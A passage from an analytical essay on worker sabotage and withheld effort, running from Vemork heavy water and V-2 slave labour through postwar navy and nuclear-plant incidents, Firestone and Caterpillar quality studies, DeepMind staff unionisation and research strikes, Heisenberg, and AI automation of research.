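Nine months later, 173 American bombers attacked the plant and the nearby town of Rjukan. They badly damaged the factory and the power station but hardly touched the heavy-water unit in the cellar. The attack destroyed only about 60 kilograms of heavy water and killed more than 20 Norwegian civilians. But it led the Germans to end production at Vemork. In February 1944 three Norwegians sank the ferry carrying away partly concentrated heavy water equivalent to about 600 kilograms of the finished product. The sinking killed fourteen Norwegians and four German soldiers.

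Brun later calculated that Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork, about half of what it might have received without the Allied operations. The three successful operations destroyed about 1.2 tons, so more than half of the shortfall must have been heavy water that the plant never made. Brun knew the plant well, but he had taken part in the campaign he was assessing. His estimate also covers the raids and bombing, and does not separate out what he achieved inside the plant.

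Losing half the supply did not stop a German atomic bomb. In Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues (1995), *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945*, the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes explains that Germany had given up trying to build one by the autumn of 1942, before any Allied operation against Vemork. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had asked the physicists how long a bomb would take, and they had told him not to count on anything for three or four years. (Historians still dispute whether one of them, Werner Heisenberg, deliberately held the work back.)

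Germany did continue a smaller project to build a reactor, perhaps to power submarines, but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum says the operations denied Germany the heavy water it needed to do so. Grimnes more cautiously considers the shortage a plausible cause, alongside the low priority of nuclear research and the Allied bombing of Germany. His view is more convincing, because an extra 2.5 tons of heavy water would not have solved those other problems.

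### Inspection and terror

German managers could try to catch spoiled work or frighten workers out of spoiling it. If an inspector rejected a part that Birnbaum's group had made to the wrong size, it did not reach an aircraft, but the factory still lost the time and material used to make it.

At Mittelwerk, the Germans relied heavily on terror. The Gestapo stepped up its surveillance in 1944, and the SS publicly hanged prisoners for "sabotage", as the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor* describes. Helmut Bischoff, head of security for the V-weapons programme, was largely responsible for a further increase in executions in early 1945.

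This terror probably deterred some saboteurs, but it also worked against the factory's need for skilled and careful workers. In June 1944 the company's directors had to issue a confidential order forbidding German civilian workers to beat prisoners or stab them with sharp instruments. To get better work from the prisoners, whom the SS might hang for a mistake, the company also supplied the camp with shoes and introduced bonuses that prisoners could spend in the canteen.

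Hanging prisoners on little proof could also make the missiles worse. A prisoner who damaged a part by accident had a clear incentive to hide the fault and hope it would not show until after launch, because his supervisor might call it sabotage if he reported it. It is not possible to tell from the surviving evidence how many faults prisoners hid for this reason.

The police also removed people the camp's administration depended on. Otto Förschner, the commandant for most of the camp's existence, had given administrative jobs to German political prisoners, several of whom turned out to be resistance leaders. After the arrests of November 1944, he and his officers gave positions of responsibility to criminal prisoners instead. The SS replaced Förschner in February 1945, partly because its security service objected to his reliance on the political prisoners.

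Conditions at the factory killed far more prisoners than the hangings did. Neufeld estimates that the V-2 programme at Mittelwerk killed at least 10,000 prisoners, many of them in the first winter, when they lived and dug in the tunnels. The missile itself killed a little over 5,000 people on the Allied side.

### Prisoners and paid engineers

Historians can show that workers delayed German production, spoiled some parts and helped the Allies to halve the supply of heavy water. None of the evidence shows that sabotage by workers made a major German weapon fail. Forced labourers helped the German war effort much more than they harmed it. The film published by German History in Documents and Images argues that without millions of foreign workers the war economy could not have lasted until May 1945.

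Successful sabotage could still have been more common than the records suggest. If foreign workers, who made a quarter of the projectiles in 1944, had secretly disabled one in every hundred of theirs, one projectile in 400 would have been a sabotaged dud. Gunners would have had trouble noticing so few among the ordinary failures, but the sabotage might have saved some lives.

Forced labourers are a poor guide to how often paid professionals commit sabotage. Many prisoners at Mittelwerk wanted Germany to lose the war and had no stake in the missile's success. Most engineers at a defence firm or a frontier lab have chosen their employer, earn a good salary and want the product to work. If they come to oppose it, they can usually resign, which a prisoner could not do. A smaller share of these engineers would probably want to cause damage.

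The prisoners are an equally poor guide to how much damage one professional could do. Guards and foremen watched them closely, and a prisoner on the line, unlike a designer, could spoil only the parts he handled. An engineer also faces weaker threats, since a company can dismiss or sue him but cannot starve or hang him. The company also depends on his judgement in work that a supervisor may not fully understand.

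Brun was more like a modern professional than the prisoners were. He had a degree, worked as a manager and knew the whole plant. But he worked under an army that had invaded his country. Norsk Hydro's leaders also opposed German demands, and early in 1943 the occupiers arrested the managing director, Bjarne Eriksen, and sent him to a concentration camp in Germany. Brun could harm the occupiers' project without turning against his own country or, in any ordinary sense, his employer.

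## What have workers sabotaged in defence firms and armed forces since 1945?

The people accused of sabotaging Western weapons since 1945 were mostly junior sailors, shipyard hands and factory workers. Unlike the prisoners at Mittelwerk, few obviously wanted the side they worked for to lose a war. The fullest records are the US Navy's from the Vietnam War. Elsewhere the evidence consists of single incidents, and in several of them nobody has established who did the damage.

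### The US Navy during the Vietnam War

A memorandum in the Naval Investigative Service's *Statistical Information on Lost, Stolen or Missing Government Equipment* (1971) lists 1,261 investigations of damage or attempted damage to Navy property in the fiscal years 1969 to 1971. The yearly total rose from 365 to 488, even though the count for 1971 stops ten days before the end of the fiscal year. Of those 488, 191 concerned sabotage, 135 arson and 162 "wrongful destruction".

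The figure of 488 is a year's investigations, not confirmed attacks on the fleet. Investigators must sometimes have found that the cause was a worn bearing or a careless smoker. A later study, published in the Naval Investigative Service's *NIS Bulletin* (1973), gives some idea of how many suspected cases were confirmed. Psychiatrists at the Navy's Bureau of Medicine and Surgery started with 145 people whom the service had investigated over three years for sabotage, arson or wilful destruction, and kept 48. They excluded some people because there was too little evidence to charge them, or because the damage turned out to be the result of an accident or negligence. But they also excluded people whose personnel files were incomplete, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of the suspects were innocent.

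The list of 145 people is also much shorter than the list of 1,261 investigations. The two lists cover periods that only partly overlap, and the list of people may be incomplete. Still, a gap that large suggests that most investigations never produced a suspect.

The 48 offenders were on average 19.7 years old and held pay grade E-3, the third-lowest enlisted grade. Thirty-one committed the offence aboard ship, and a third claimed to have been drunk. Forty-seven acted out of general unhappiness with the Navy. The remaining sailor damaged an aircraft's bomb rack to slow the bombing of Vietnam. Two others tried to stop their ship from sailing, one because he wanted to stay with a wife he thought was mentally ill and the other because he wanted to stay with a new girlfriend.

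The arsonists differed from the other saboteurs. Eight of the 19 had a history of setting fires before they joined, and three were psychotic at the time of the offence. The psychiatrists thought the typical saboteur, arsonists aside, was much like any other sailor who was often in trouble, and they warned against using their profile to judge individuals.

Congress investigated discipline in the US Navy after racial violence on the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* and a protest on another carrier, *Constellation*, in the autumn of 1972. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report by the Special Subcommittee on Disciplinary Problems in the US Navy* (1973) refers to a list of "literally hundreds" of suspected cases of sabotage over two years. The subcommittee acknowledged that many of these might prove to be accidents, but also suspected that investigators had classed some real sabotage as accidental.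 It found no sign of an organised campaign.

The subcommittee thought that the antiwar movement had "some effect" and that stricter discipline would reduce the problem. The Navy's evidence gives little support to the first claim. Its investigators found no political motive in any of the 1,261 investigations, and its psychiatrists found one antiwar saboteur among 48. The Navy's evidence was better because its staff had worked through the case files, while the subcommittee offered only an impression. Even so, a sailor facing a court martial had good reason to blame drink or boredom rather than admit he opposed the war.

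The two best-known cases date from 1972. In late July, days before the carrier *Ranger* was due to leave California for Vietnam, metal objects wrecked one of its main reduction gears, which transmit power from the engines to the propellers. The repairs cost $800,000 and delayed the ship by three and a half months, according to Displaced Films' *Ranger Trial Begins*, a reproduction of an antiwar press report. The Navy charged a 21-year-old engine-room sailor with sabotage in time of war, which carried up to 35 years in prison. His lawyer considered the evidence circumstantial, according to Displaced Films' *Ranger Sabotage Trial*. A court martial acquitted him in 1973.

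The other case was a fire on the carrier *Forrestal*. In December 1972 a court martial convicted a 19-year-old seaman apprentice of arson and sabotage and sentenced him to five years in prison. The radical newspaper Fifth Estate put the damage at $12 million and portrayed the sailor as a convenient culprit in *Navy Jams Sailors As Sabotage Incidents Mount* (1972). The newspaper had its own reasons to doubt the Navy, and its damage figure may be too high. But navies sometimes accuse the wrong person. Fifty years later a court martial acquitted a sailor charged with starting the fire that ruined the assault ship *Bonhomme Richard*, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sailor acquitted of arson in San Diego Navy ship fire* (2022).

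### Civilian workers

Civilians build and repair most warships and military aircraft, and they have caused some of the worst damage. In 2008 a worker at Boeing's plant in Ridley Park, near Philadelphia, who was upset about a job transfer, cut a bundle of wires in a Chinook transport helicopter on the assembly line. Boeing discovered the damage before the helicopter left the plant and briefly stopped the line. The worker later pleaded guilty.

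In May 2012 a civilian painter set fire to the submarine USS *Miami* during an overhaul at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. He suffered from anxiety and wanted to go home early. The fire burned for hours and gutted the forward compartments. The Navy at first intended to repair the submarine, but scrapped it after the estimated cost rose to several hundred million dollars. The painter pleaded guilty and received a sentence of just over 17 years.

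In 2023 someone cut cables on HMS *Glasgow*, a British frigate that BAE Systems was fitting out on the Clyde. The company treated the damage as deliberate. Press reports linked it to a contractor's dispute over pay, but this is unproven.

### The Hamburg corvettes

The *Emden* is a new German Navy corvette, a small warship, built by the Blohm+Voss shipyard in Hamburg. In January 2025 a check found several kilograms of metal shavings in its drive, according to media reports cited in Volksstimme's *Sabotageversuch an Marineschiff*. The head of the navy, Jan Christian Kaack, said the following month that saboteurs had damaged more than one vessel, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Festnahmen wegen Verdachts der Sabotage an Kriegsschiffen in Hamburg*.

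Police arrested two men, a Romanian and a Greek who worked at the port, a year later, on 3 February 2026, according to *Arrests made for attempted sabotage against navy ships* (2026), a notice from Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Prosecutors suspected them of a series of acts in 2025, including putting abrasive grit in an engine, making holes in fresh-water lines and disabling electrical safety switches. Marine Insight's *2 port workers arrested for attempted sabotage of German Navy warships* reports that the men had access because they had been painting another corvette, the *Köln*, in June 2025.

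The case against them soon weakened. The warrants rested on an incident aboard the *Köln* on 26 June 2025, when somebody cut the power to some of the ship's components and created a risk of fire. Prosecutors said in a statement published in Hamburger Allgemeine Rundschau's *Versuchte Sabotagehandlungen* that it was still highly likely that one of the two had done this on purpose. But after reconstructing the events again, they could not tell which one, and they no longer thought it probable that the men had acted together. Both suspects went free in March.

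Prosecutors had dropped the case by 11 August 2026 (Tageblatt, *Sabotageversuch an Marineschiff*). They still maintain that someone tampered with the corvettes, according to *Sabotageversuch an Marineschiff in Hamburg* in the local newspaper MOPO. To hold each man responsible for what the other did, they would have had to prove a common plan. Without that proof, each man could argue that the other had done it.

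Even a conviction would not have explained the shavings on the *Emden*. A check found them five months before the incident on the *Köln*, and the warrants did not cover them.

### Nuclear plants

Some workers have also damaged equipment at nuclear power stations, whose operators screen staff and control access as defence firms do. Bunn and Sagan cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that identified 32 "possibly deliberate" damaging acts at 24 reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980. The study attributed most of them to insiders. Like the Navy's figures, this is a count of suspected cases.

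The most violent attack was at Koeberg, South Africa, in 1982. Rodney Wilkinson, a white South African fencing champion with access to the site, set off explosives on the steel pressure vessel of a reactor that had not yet begun operating. He was working with the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting the apartheid government, and he later gave interviews about the attack. Koeberg is better classed as political sabotage, because the ANC's quarrel was with the state. Bunn and Sagan view the attack as a message to management, which does not fit well with their own account of Wilkinson's link to the ANC.

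In 2012, workers at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California found engine coolant in the oil system of a backup diesel generator. The generator would have failed if the plant had lost its outside power supply. The reactors were already shut down, so the contamination had no immediate effect. An internal investigation found "evidence of potential tampering" but did not prove that anyone had contaminated the oil deliberately.

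The damage was greater at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium. In August 2014 someone apparently drained the lubricating oil from the Doel 4 reactor's steam turbine on purpose. The loss of oil badly damaged the turbine, and the reactor stayed out of service until December. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so the main loss was four months of electricity. Investigators suspected an insider but did not publicly identify a culprit.

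### Comparing the cases

The table separates acts that a court has proved or the saboteur has admitted from those that remain an accusation or a suspicion.

| Target | Worker and access | Motive | Damage and delay | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Forrestal*, 1972 | Seaman apprentice in the crew | Not established | Fire; $12 million by one newspaper's figure | The fire itself | Proven: convicted, five years |
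| Koeberg, 1982 | Insider working with the ANC | Opposition to apartheid | Explosion on a reactor vessel before the plant opened | The explosion itself | Admitted in later interviews |
| Chinook, 2008 | Worker on the assembly line | Anger at a job transfer | Cut wires; line stopped briefly | Discovered in the plant | Proven: guilty plea |
| USS *Miami*, 2012 | Civilian painter during an overhaul | Wanted to leave work early | Submarine scrapped | The fire itself | Proven: guilty plea, about 17 years |
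| USS *Ranger*, 1972 | Engine-room sailor accused | Not established | $800,000; three and a half months | Gear damage days before sailing | Charged: acquitted |
| Corvette *Köln*, 2025 | Two men doing painting work suspected | Unknown | Power cut to components; risk of fire | Interrupted before a fire started | Suspected: arrests, case dropped |
| Corvette *Emden*, found 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Metal shavings in the drive | A check in January 2025 | Suspected: culprit unknown |
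| HMS *Glasgow*, 2023 | Unknown; access to the yard | Possibly a pay dispute | Cut cables that needed replacing | Discovered during fitting-out | Suspected: culprit not established |
| San Onofre, 2012 | Probably an insider | Unknown | Backup generator would have failed | Coolant in the oil system | Suspected: tampering not proven |
| Doel 4, 2014 | Probably an insider | Unknown | Wrecked turbine; about four months | Loss of turbine oil | Suspected: no culprit identified |

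Personal discontent is the most common known motive. It was the motive in the Chinook case and for nearly all of the Navy's 48 offenders, though "grievance" is too strong a word for some of them. The painter on the *Miami* and the two sailors who wanted to stay at home damaged their ships to get out of something. A manager looking for resentment towards the employer could easily overlook people like them.

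The *Miami* case also shows that a saboteur's motive is a poor guide to how much damage he will do. The man who destroyed that nuclear submarine wanted a few hours off work, while the sailor who wanted to slow the bombing of Vietnam damaged one bomb rack.

Hamburg is the only case with much reason to suspect a foreign state. Somebody damaged more than one warship there over several months, while Germany's military intelligence service was warning of Russian sabotage. In January 2026 Germany toughened its laws against "disposable agents", untrained people whom a foreign service recruits, often through social media, and pays to cause damage. Prosecutors looked into whether someone had paid the two suspects. Greek police had seized documents linked to 19 bank accounts from one of them, according to Marine Insight, but nobody has publicly shown that any of the money came from a foreign service.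 MOPO reports that it is still unclear who was behind the tampering.

Resentment among the yard's workers could also explain damage to several ships, especially if more than one person was responsible. A payment or a message from a recruiter would be much better evidence of a state's involvement than the choice of target, since saboteurs who work in a naval yard will usually damage naval ships whatever their reasons. There is even less public evidence of foreign involvement in the *Glasgow*, San Onofre and Doel cases. An outside organisation was involved at Koeberg, but it was a South African liberation movement.

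Low-ranking workers did the worst proven damage to weapons. A painter destroyed the *Miami*, a seaman apprentice was convicted over the *Forrestal*, and none of the known culprits in the military cases was a senior engineer or a manager. They had physical access, often to cramped spaces where nobody was watching. Ships are especially exposed during construction and overhaul, when many outside workers come aboard.

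The number of junior workers among known saboteurs does not show that they are more dangerous than engineers. Sailors and tradesmen far outnumber senior engineers on a ship or in a yard, so they would make up most of a list of saboteurs even if both groups were equally likely to commit sabotage. Their sabotage, typically a fire or a cut cable, is also easier to recognise than an engineer's deliberate error in a calculation.

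None of these acts stopped a weapons programme. Boeing went on building Chinooks, Koeberg later produced electricity, and the US Navy lost one submarine from a large class. Suspected sabotage surged during the Vietnam War, but the House Armed Services Committee still judged the Navy's overall performance in the war commendable and cited the *Kitty Hawk*'s record-breaking deployment.

Repairs to the *Ranger* cost little for an aircraft carrier, but the Navy went without the ship for three and a half months of a war. In Hamburg, prosecutors believed the damage would have seriously harmed the corvettes, or at least delayed their departure, if no one had found it. Early discovery limited the loss there, as it did with the Chinook, although in Hamburg it did not reveal who was responsible.

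The programmes survived largely because each saboteur damaged a single ship, aircraft or machine, and the organisation had others or could make repairs. A fault in a shared design or shared software would affect far more of them. The workers convicted in the military cases had access to one copy of the product and no control over its design.

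## How much damage does withheld effort do?

Withheld effort is harder to detect than a cut cable because the product still looks finished. To measure the damage, an employer would have to compare the product with what the same workers would have made if they had been trying. Nobody has published such a comparison for a weapons programme or an AI company. The best substitutes come from two American manufacturers in the 1990s, where long labour disputes gave workers a reason to take less care and customers used the products long enough to discover the defects.

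### Tyres from Decatur

In August 2000 Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres because their treads were peeling off, mostly on Ford Explorers. US safety regulators linked the tyres they were investigating to 271 deaths and more than 800 injuries. Many of the bad tyres came from a Firestone plant in Decatur, Illinois, which had recently had a long and bitter labour dispute.

Early in 1994 the company had demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, and a 30 per cent pay cut for new recruits. The contract expired in April, and in July the workers walked out. Firestone hired replacements, and by May 1995 the plant employed 1,048 of them alongside 371 permanent workers. The union then gave up the strike, but the company took the strikers back only gradually, and the two sides did not settle until December 1996.

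Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared Decatur's tyres with tyres of the same size from two other plants. The plant in Wilson, North Carolina, had no union, and the one in Joliette, Quebec, had a six-month strike of its own but used no replacement workers. They used 2,597 claims against Firestone for damage or injury, a separate set of complaints to the regulator, and Firestone's own engineering tests.

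Four years after production, tyres made at Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as tyres from the other plants. Part of that gap could exist because Decatur had always made worse tyres. Krueger and Mas therefore also compared the rise in Decatur's claims during the dispute years with the change at the other plants over the same years, adjusting for the tyres' age, model and number produced. By this measure, the dispute multiplied claims by 4.4. Tyres from Decatur's dispute years made up 9 per cent of production from 1991 to 1999 but about half of the failures.

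Even so, nearly all the tyres were sound. By 2000, about one in 400 of those made at Decatur in 1995 had come back under warranty with a separated tread, not counting failures that owners never reported. A manager who only counted the tyres leaving the plant would have missed the problem. *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*, an NBER summary of the research, gives Krueger and Mas's estimate that the excess defects killed more than 40 people, and that without the recall the toll would probably have more than doubled.

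Firestone blamed the Explorer's design and Ford's advice to keep tyre pressure low. Both would have affected tyres from every plant. Decatur's dispute-era tyres still failed more often in the engineering tests, which held pressure, speed, load and temperature constant. Others suspected damp in the old building or a shortened curing process, but those faults would explain the pattern only if they had worsened around 1994 and improved after 1996.

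Withheld effort is harder to separate from the other effects of the dispute. The replacements were inexperienced, and one retired tyre builder said the trade took two years to learn. The shifts were exhausting. Workers also testified that the company ordered them to pierce blisters in the sidewalls with an awl, and that production quotas hurt quality.

In the monthly figures, defects were especially common in early 1994, when Firestone demanded concessions, and again in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside their replacements. The replacements and the 12-hour shifts came after early 1994, so they cannot explain the first rise, but angry workers taking less care can. The later rise could have several causes. The union complained, for example, that supervisors gave returning strikers the hardest jobs on the worst machines.

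Workers at Decatur had a good deal of discretion over how carefully they wrapped the steel belts, and slightly less care over thousands of tyres could have been enough to cause the failures without anyone intending them. Krueger and Mas also warn against applying their results elsewhere, since the data became public only because the tyres had failed so badly. Labour disputes that don't harm the product don't lead to such investigations.

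### Bulldozers at auction

Caterpillar, the world's largest maker of construction machinery, and the United Auto Workers began a long dispute when their contract expired in 1991. Over the next six and a half years, the union held two strikes and dozens of brief walkouts, and the company threatened to replace strikers permanently. Between the strikes, union members worked without a contract, and their leaders started an official work-to-rule campaign. Because the campaign was official, the case is better evidence on withheld effort than Decatur, where nobody announced a slowdown.

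Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, collected more than 48,000 sales of used Caterpillar machines at auctions between 1994 and 2002. Buyers at an auction can see how a machine has aged, including faults that the factory missed. Serial numbers gave the country of manufacture, and since Caterpillar made some models both in the United States and abroad, Mas could compare American machines with foreign ones of the same model and production year, sold in the same year:

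effect of dispute = (US price − foreign price, dispute years) − (US price − foreign price, other years)

Mas estimated that the dispute cut the value of American machines made in those years by about 5 per cent, using the same models made abroad as a comparison. For example, if an American bulldozer normally sells for $105,000 and its foreign equivalent for $100,000, a loss of that size means the American one sells for only about $100,000 while the foreign price stays the same. American machines from the dispute years also got worse condition reports, and their owners resold them more often. Mas put the total loss from inferior machines at $400 million or more.

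A slump in construction would have lowered the price of both American and foreign machines, so comparing the two removes most of its effect. Caterpillar's American output also fell by about 12 per cent relative to its foreign output. That scarcity should have raised American prices, so the loss of quality may have been slightly larger than estimated.

Rumour is a more serious problem, because buyers who had heard that Caterpillar's quality was slipping might have bid less for a good machine. The Economist reported in 1993 that customers and dealers were hearing this, and the people writing condition reports could have heard it too. But a memo from inside the company provides some evidence that quality did fall. In it, the manager of the plant at Aurora, Illinois, described its quality in July 1992 as the worst in the plant's history. The first strike had ended in April 1992 and the next began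 in 1994, so replacements for strikers cannot explain the poor quality that month. They may explain some of the later defects, because office staff and temporary workers helped to run the plants during the second strike.

The campaign did not win the dispute. The contract the union ratified in 1998 was almost identical to what Caterpillar had been offering all along, and Mas calculates that the company's savings on labour most likely exceeded its losses from poor quality. Customers, who had no say in the dispute, bore many of those losses. Because the defects took years to appear, they could not do their full harm to Caterpillar while the workers were still bargaining.

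### When small losses multiply

Neither study measured effort itself, so neither shows how much damage a given amount of slacking does. The damage depends heavily on how one person's work combines with another's.

If ten people each pick apples, the harvest is the sum of what they pick. When all ten work at 95 per cent of their normal effort, they bring in 95 per cent of the normal harvest. But if ten people carry out successive stages of one product, and each stage preserves only part of the value that reaches it, the fractions multiply:

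0.95 × 0.95 × … (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The same small loss of effort now reduces the value by 40 per cent. The economist Michael Kremer developed this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

| Effort, in a team of ten | Output if work adds up | Output if work multiplies |
|---|---|---|
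| All ten at 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 60 per cent |
| One at 95 per cent, the rest at full effort | 99.5 per cent | 95 per cent |
| One at half effort, the rest at full effort | 95 per cent | 50 per cent |
| One stops completely, the rest at full effort | 90 per cent | Nothing |

Real production is seldom so fragile, because inspectors catch some of the bad work and someone redoes it. The loss is then delay and waste. Decatur's plant manager testified that scrap rose during the dispute, which suggests that the plant was throwing away some of its worst tyres.

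In a single training run, the contributions of the data, training code, chips and later tuning act more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added up. Excellent code cannot make up for carelessly filtered data, and a lazy choice early on can lower the value of all the work that follows.

The research that leads up to the run is closer to a sum of each person's work. Many people test ideas in parallel, most of the ideas fail, and the company keeps the few that work. If one researcher tries fewer ideas, the others carry on, and a colleague may well find what he missed. The improvements compound, so ten discoveries that each cut the computing needed by 10 per cent together cut it to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent of the original. But researchers who make discoveries 5 per cent more slowly reach the same point in 1/0.95 of the time, so a year's progress would take them about 19 days longer.

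When everyone slackens a little, AI research probably behaves more like a sum than a product, because staff test as they go and can repeat a bad experiment. This judgement is based on how the work is structured, and no company has published data that would test it. Nineteen days could still matter to a frontier lab racing a competitor. The product is the better guide when one person controls a stage that nobody else understands or checks.

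### Refusing in the open

A small group of workers controlled such a stage at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland. In March 1974 an engine inspector, Bob Fulton, recognised a jet engine that the Chilean air force had sent for overhaul. It came from a Hawker Hunter, the type of aircraft that bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during the military coup six months earlier. Fulton refused to work on it, and his colleagues backed him.

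The engines sat in crates at the factory for about four years, until someone took them away one night in 1978. The workers made them useless to an air force by not overhauling them, without damaging anything. It is less certain how much this weakened Chile's air force. Felipe Bustos Sierra's documentary *Nae Pasaran* (2018) argues that it hampered the Hunter fleet, and Chile later decorated some of the workers, but the dictatorship lasted until 1990.

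Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have less control over what their employer has already supplied. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. On 27 April 2026, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* puts the total at more than 560 and reports that DeepMind staff did most of the organising and supplied about two-fifths of the signatures.

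The letter's main argument was that Google's staff cannot see what happens on a classified network, so they could neither detect nor stop a use they objected to, such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Within days, the Pentagon announced a deal with Google and several other companies. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* describes terms that allow "any lawful use" and give the companies no right to veto the government's decisions.

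In London the objectors turned to the Communication Workers Union (CWU). Its members at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with them. Fortune (2026) reported that the vote did not extend to DeepMind's employees in general. The members wanted an end to the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI, the return of the old pledge, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

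They also raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which strikers would abstain from work expected to improve core products significantly, such as the Gemini assistant (Computer Weekly, *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*). One employee told The National that workers would discuss such a strike if the company ignored the issues they raised in negotiations (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

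A research strike at Google would do damage more slowly than the boycott in East Kilbride. The Chilean engines could not fly without the missing work, but Gemini would keep working, and the Pentagon would keep the version it already had. Google would lose improvements to the next version, so customers might notice nothing for months while the company gradually fell behind its competitors. If the strikers were a small part of a large research effort, the loss would be roughly their share of it. It would be much greater if they included the only people who understood some part of the training process.

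Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily in May but agreed to mediated talks, as Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks, staff felt that the company was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, adds that Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

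The ballot was still to come on 1 December, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. She says the union would represent 1,200 staff, while earlier reports said about 1,000. The unions need more votes for than against, and the organisers hope over half of the staff will vote.

Even if Google DeepMind staff win union recognition, they might not gain a say over military contracts. Management says a recognised union may negotiate only on matters such as hours and holiday pay, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also notes that British law limits a union's influence to things like working conditions. An individual right to refuse a project may be easier to win than the cancellation of a contract, because it looks more like a working condition.

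Some employees have left instead. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts, and Alex Turner describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he fought the Pentagon deal from inside before he left. Liguori told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation for her daily work. An employer loses work when this happens, although it differs from withheld effort because she did not choose it as a form of pressure. A company that counts only strikers and resignations will underestimate the damage from an unpopular contract.

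### Did Heisenberg hold back?

An employer can respond to an open refusal by negotiating or finding someone else, but a scientist who secretly does poor work leaves the employer believing that the problem is simply hard.

The most famous claim of withheld effort concerns Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in Germany's wartime uranium project. Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) portrayed the German physicists as reluctant to build a bomb on moral grounds. Thomas Powers's *Heisenberg's War* (1993) went further, arguing that Heisenberg deliberately kept what he knew from the authorities and exaggerated the difficulties.

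Much of the evidence against this comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held Heisenberg and nine other German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946. Hidden microphones recorded their conversations, and the British government released the transcripts in 1992. When one scientist wondered whether the house had microphones, Heisenberg laughed at the idea, so he was probably not performing for an audience.

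On 6 August the prisoners heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. That evening he tried to explain to Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission, how much uranium such a bomb would need. He reasoned that the neutrons would have to double about 80 times, and that each travelled about 6 centimetres between collisions. After 80 such steps in random directions, a neutron ends up on average about √80 × 6, or 54, centimetres from where it began. He took this as the bomb's radius and spoke of a ton of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily.

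The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Heisenberg's method overestimated the amount needed because it assumed that the neutrons must stay inside the uranium for all 80 doublings. A chain reaction grows as long as fission produces neutrons faster than they escape, and a much smaller sphere can achieve that. If he had secretly worked out the right answer during the war, he had no obvious reason to give Hahn a wrong one later.

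Some evidence also supports Powers's side. Earlier that evening, before Heisenberg went through this calculation, Hahn had asked him why he used to say that a bomb needed 50 kilograms. A German army report of 1942 had also given a range of 10 to 100 kilograms. About a week later, Heisenberg explained the physics to the others largely correctly. He may have known the answer all along, or he may have passed on someone else's estimate to Hahn and then found the right method more easily because he had learned that a bomb small enough for an aircraft works. His quick recovery fits either account, but his confident mistake on the first evening is much easier to explain if he had never done the calculation properly.

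The transcripts also suggest that the moral version of the story began among the prisoners. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, another physicist, proposed that evening that they had failed because they had not wanted to succeed. Hahn replied that he did not believe it, though he was thankful they had failed. Max von Laue, who was also there, wrote in 1959 that the prisoners had developed this explanation in conversation at Farm Hall, and that he had heard nobody mention an ethical point of view.

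Heisenberg gave a more ordinary reason for Germany's failure to build a bomb. He said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the courage to ask the government for 120,000 men. A scientist can give cautious advice because he fears promising too much, and the effect on the project may be the same as if he wanted it to fail. A senior adviser could therefore do unusual damage by withholding effort, because one pessimistic estimate can persuade a government not to start a project. Even a hundred technicians working slowly can only delay a project that the government has already approved.

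### Will automation weaken researchers' leverage?

Withheld effort puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs that effort. Liguori argues that AI companies cannot withstand strikes because their systems need constant maintenance. Steinhorn adds that DeepMind's researchers are scarce and hard to replace, and that the company has had no layoffs in years. Mint, by contrast, argues that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry have weakened Google's employees since 2018, when protests led Google to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Steinhorn and Mint can both be right, since a company may lay off staff in one department while competing for a few researchers in another.

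AI could reduce even the researchers' power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

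The company produced these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent. People also still supervise the work that Claude leads. Even if all of that work could continue without them, a complete walkout would still stop 74 per cent of research, compared with over 99 per cent six months earlier. This assumes that total research is the sum of its separate parts.

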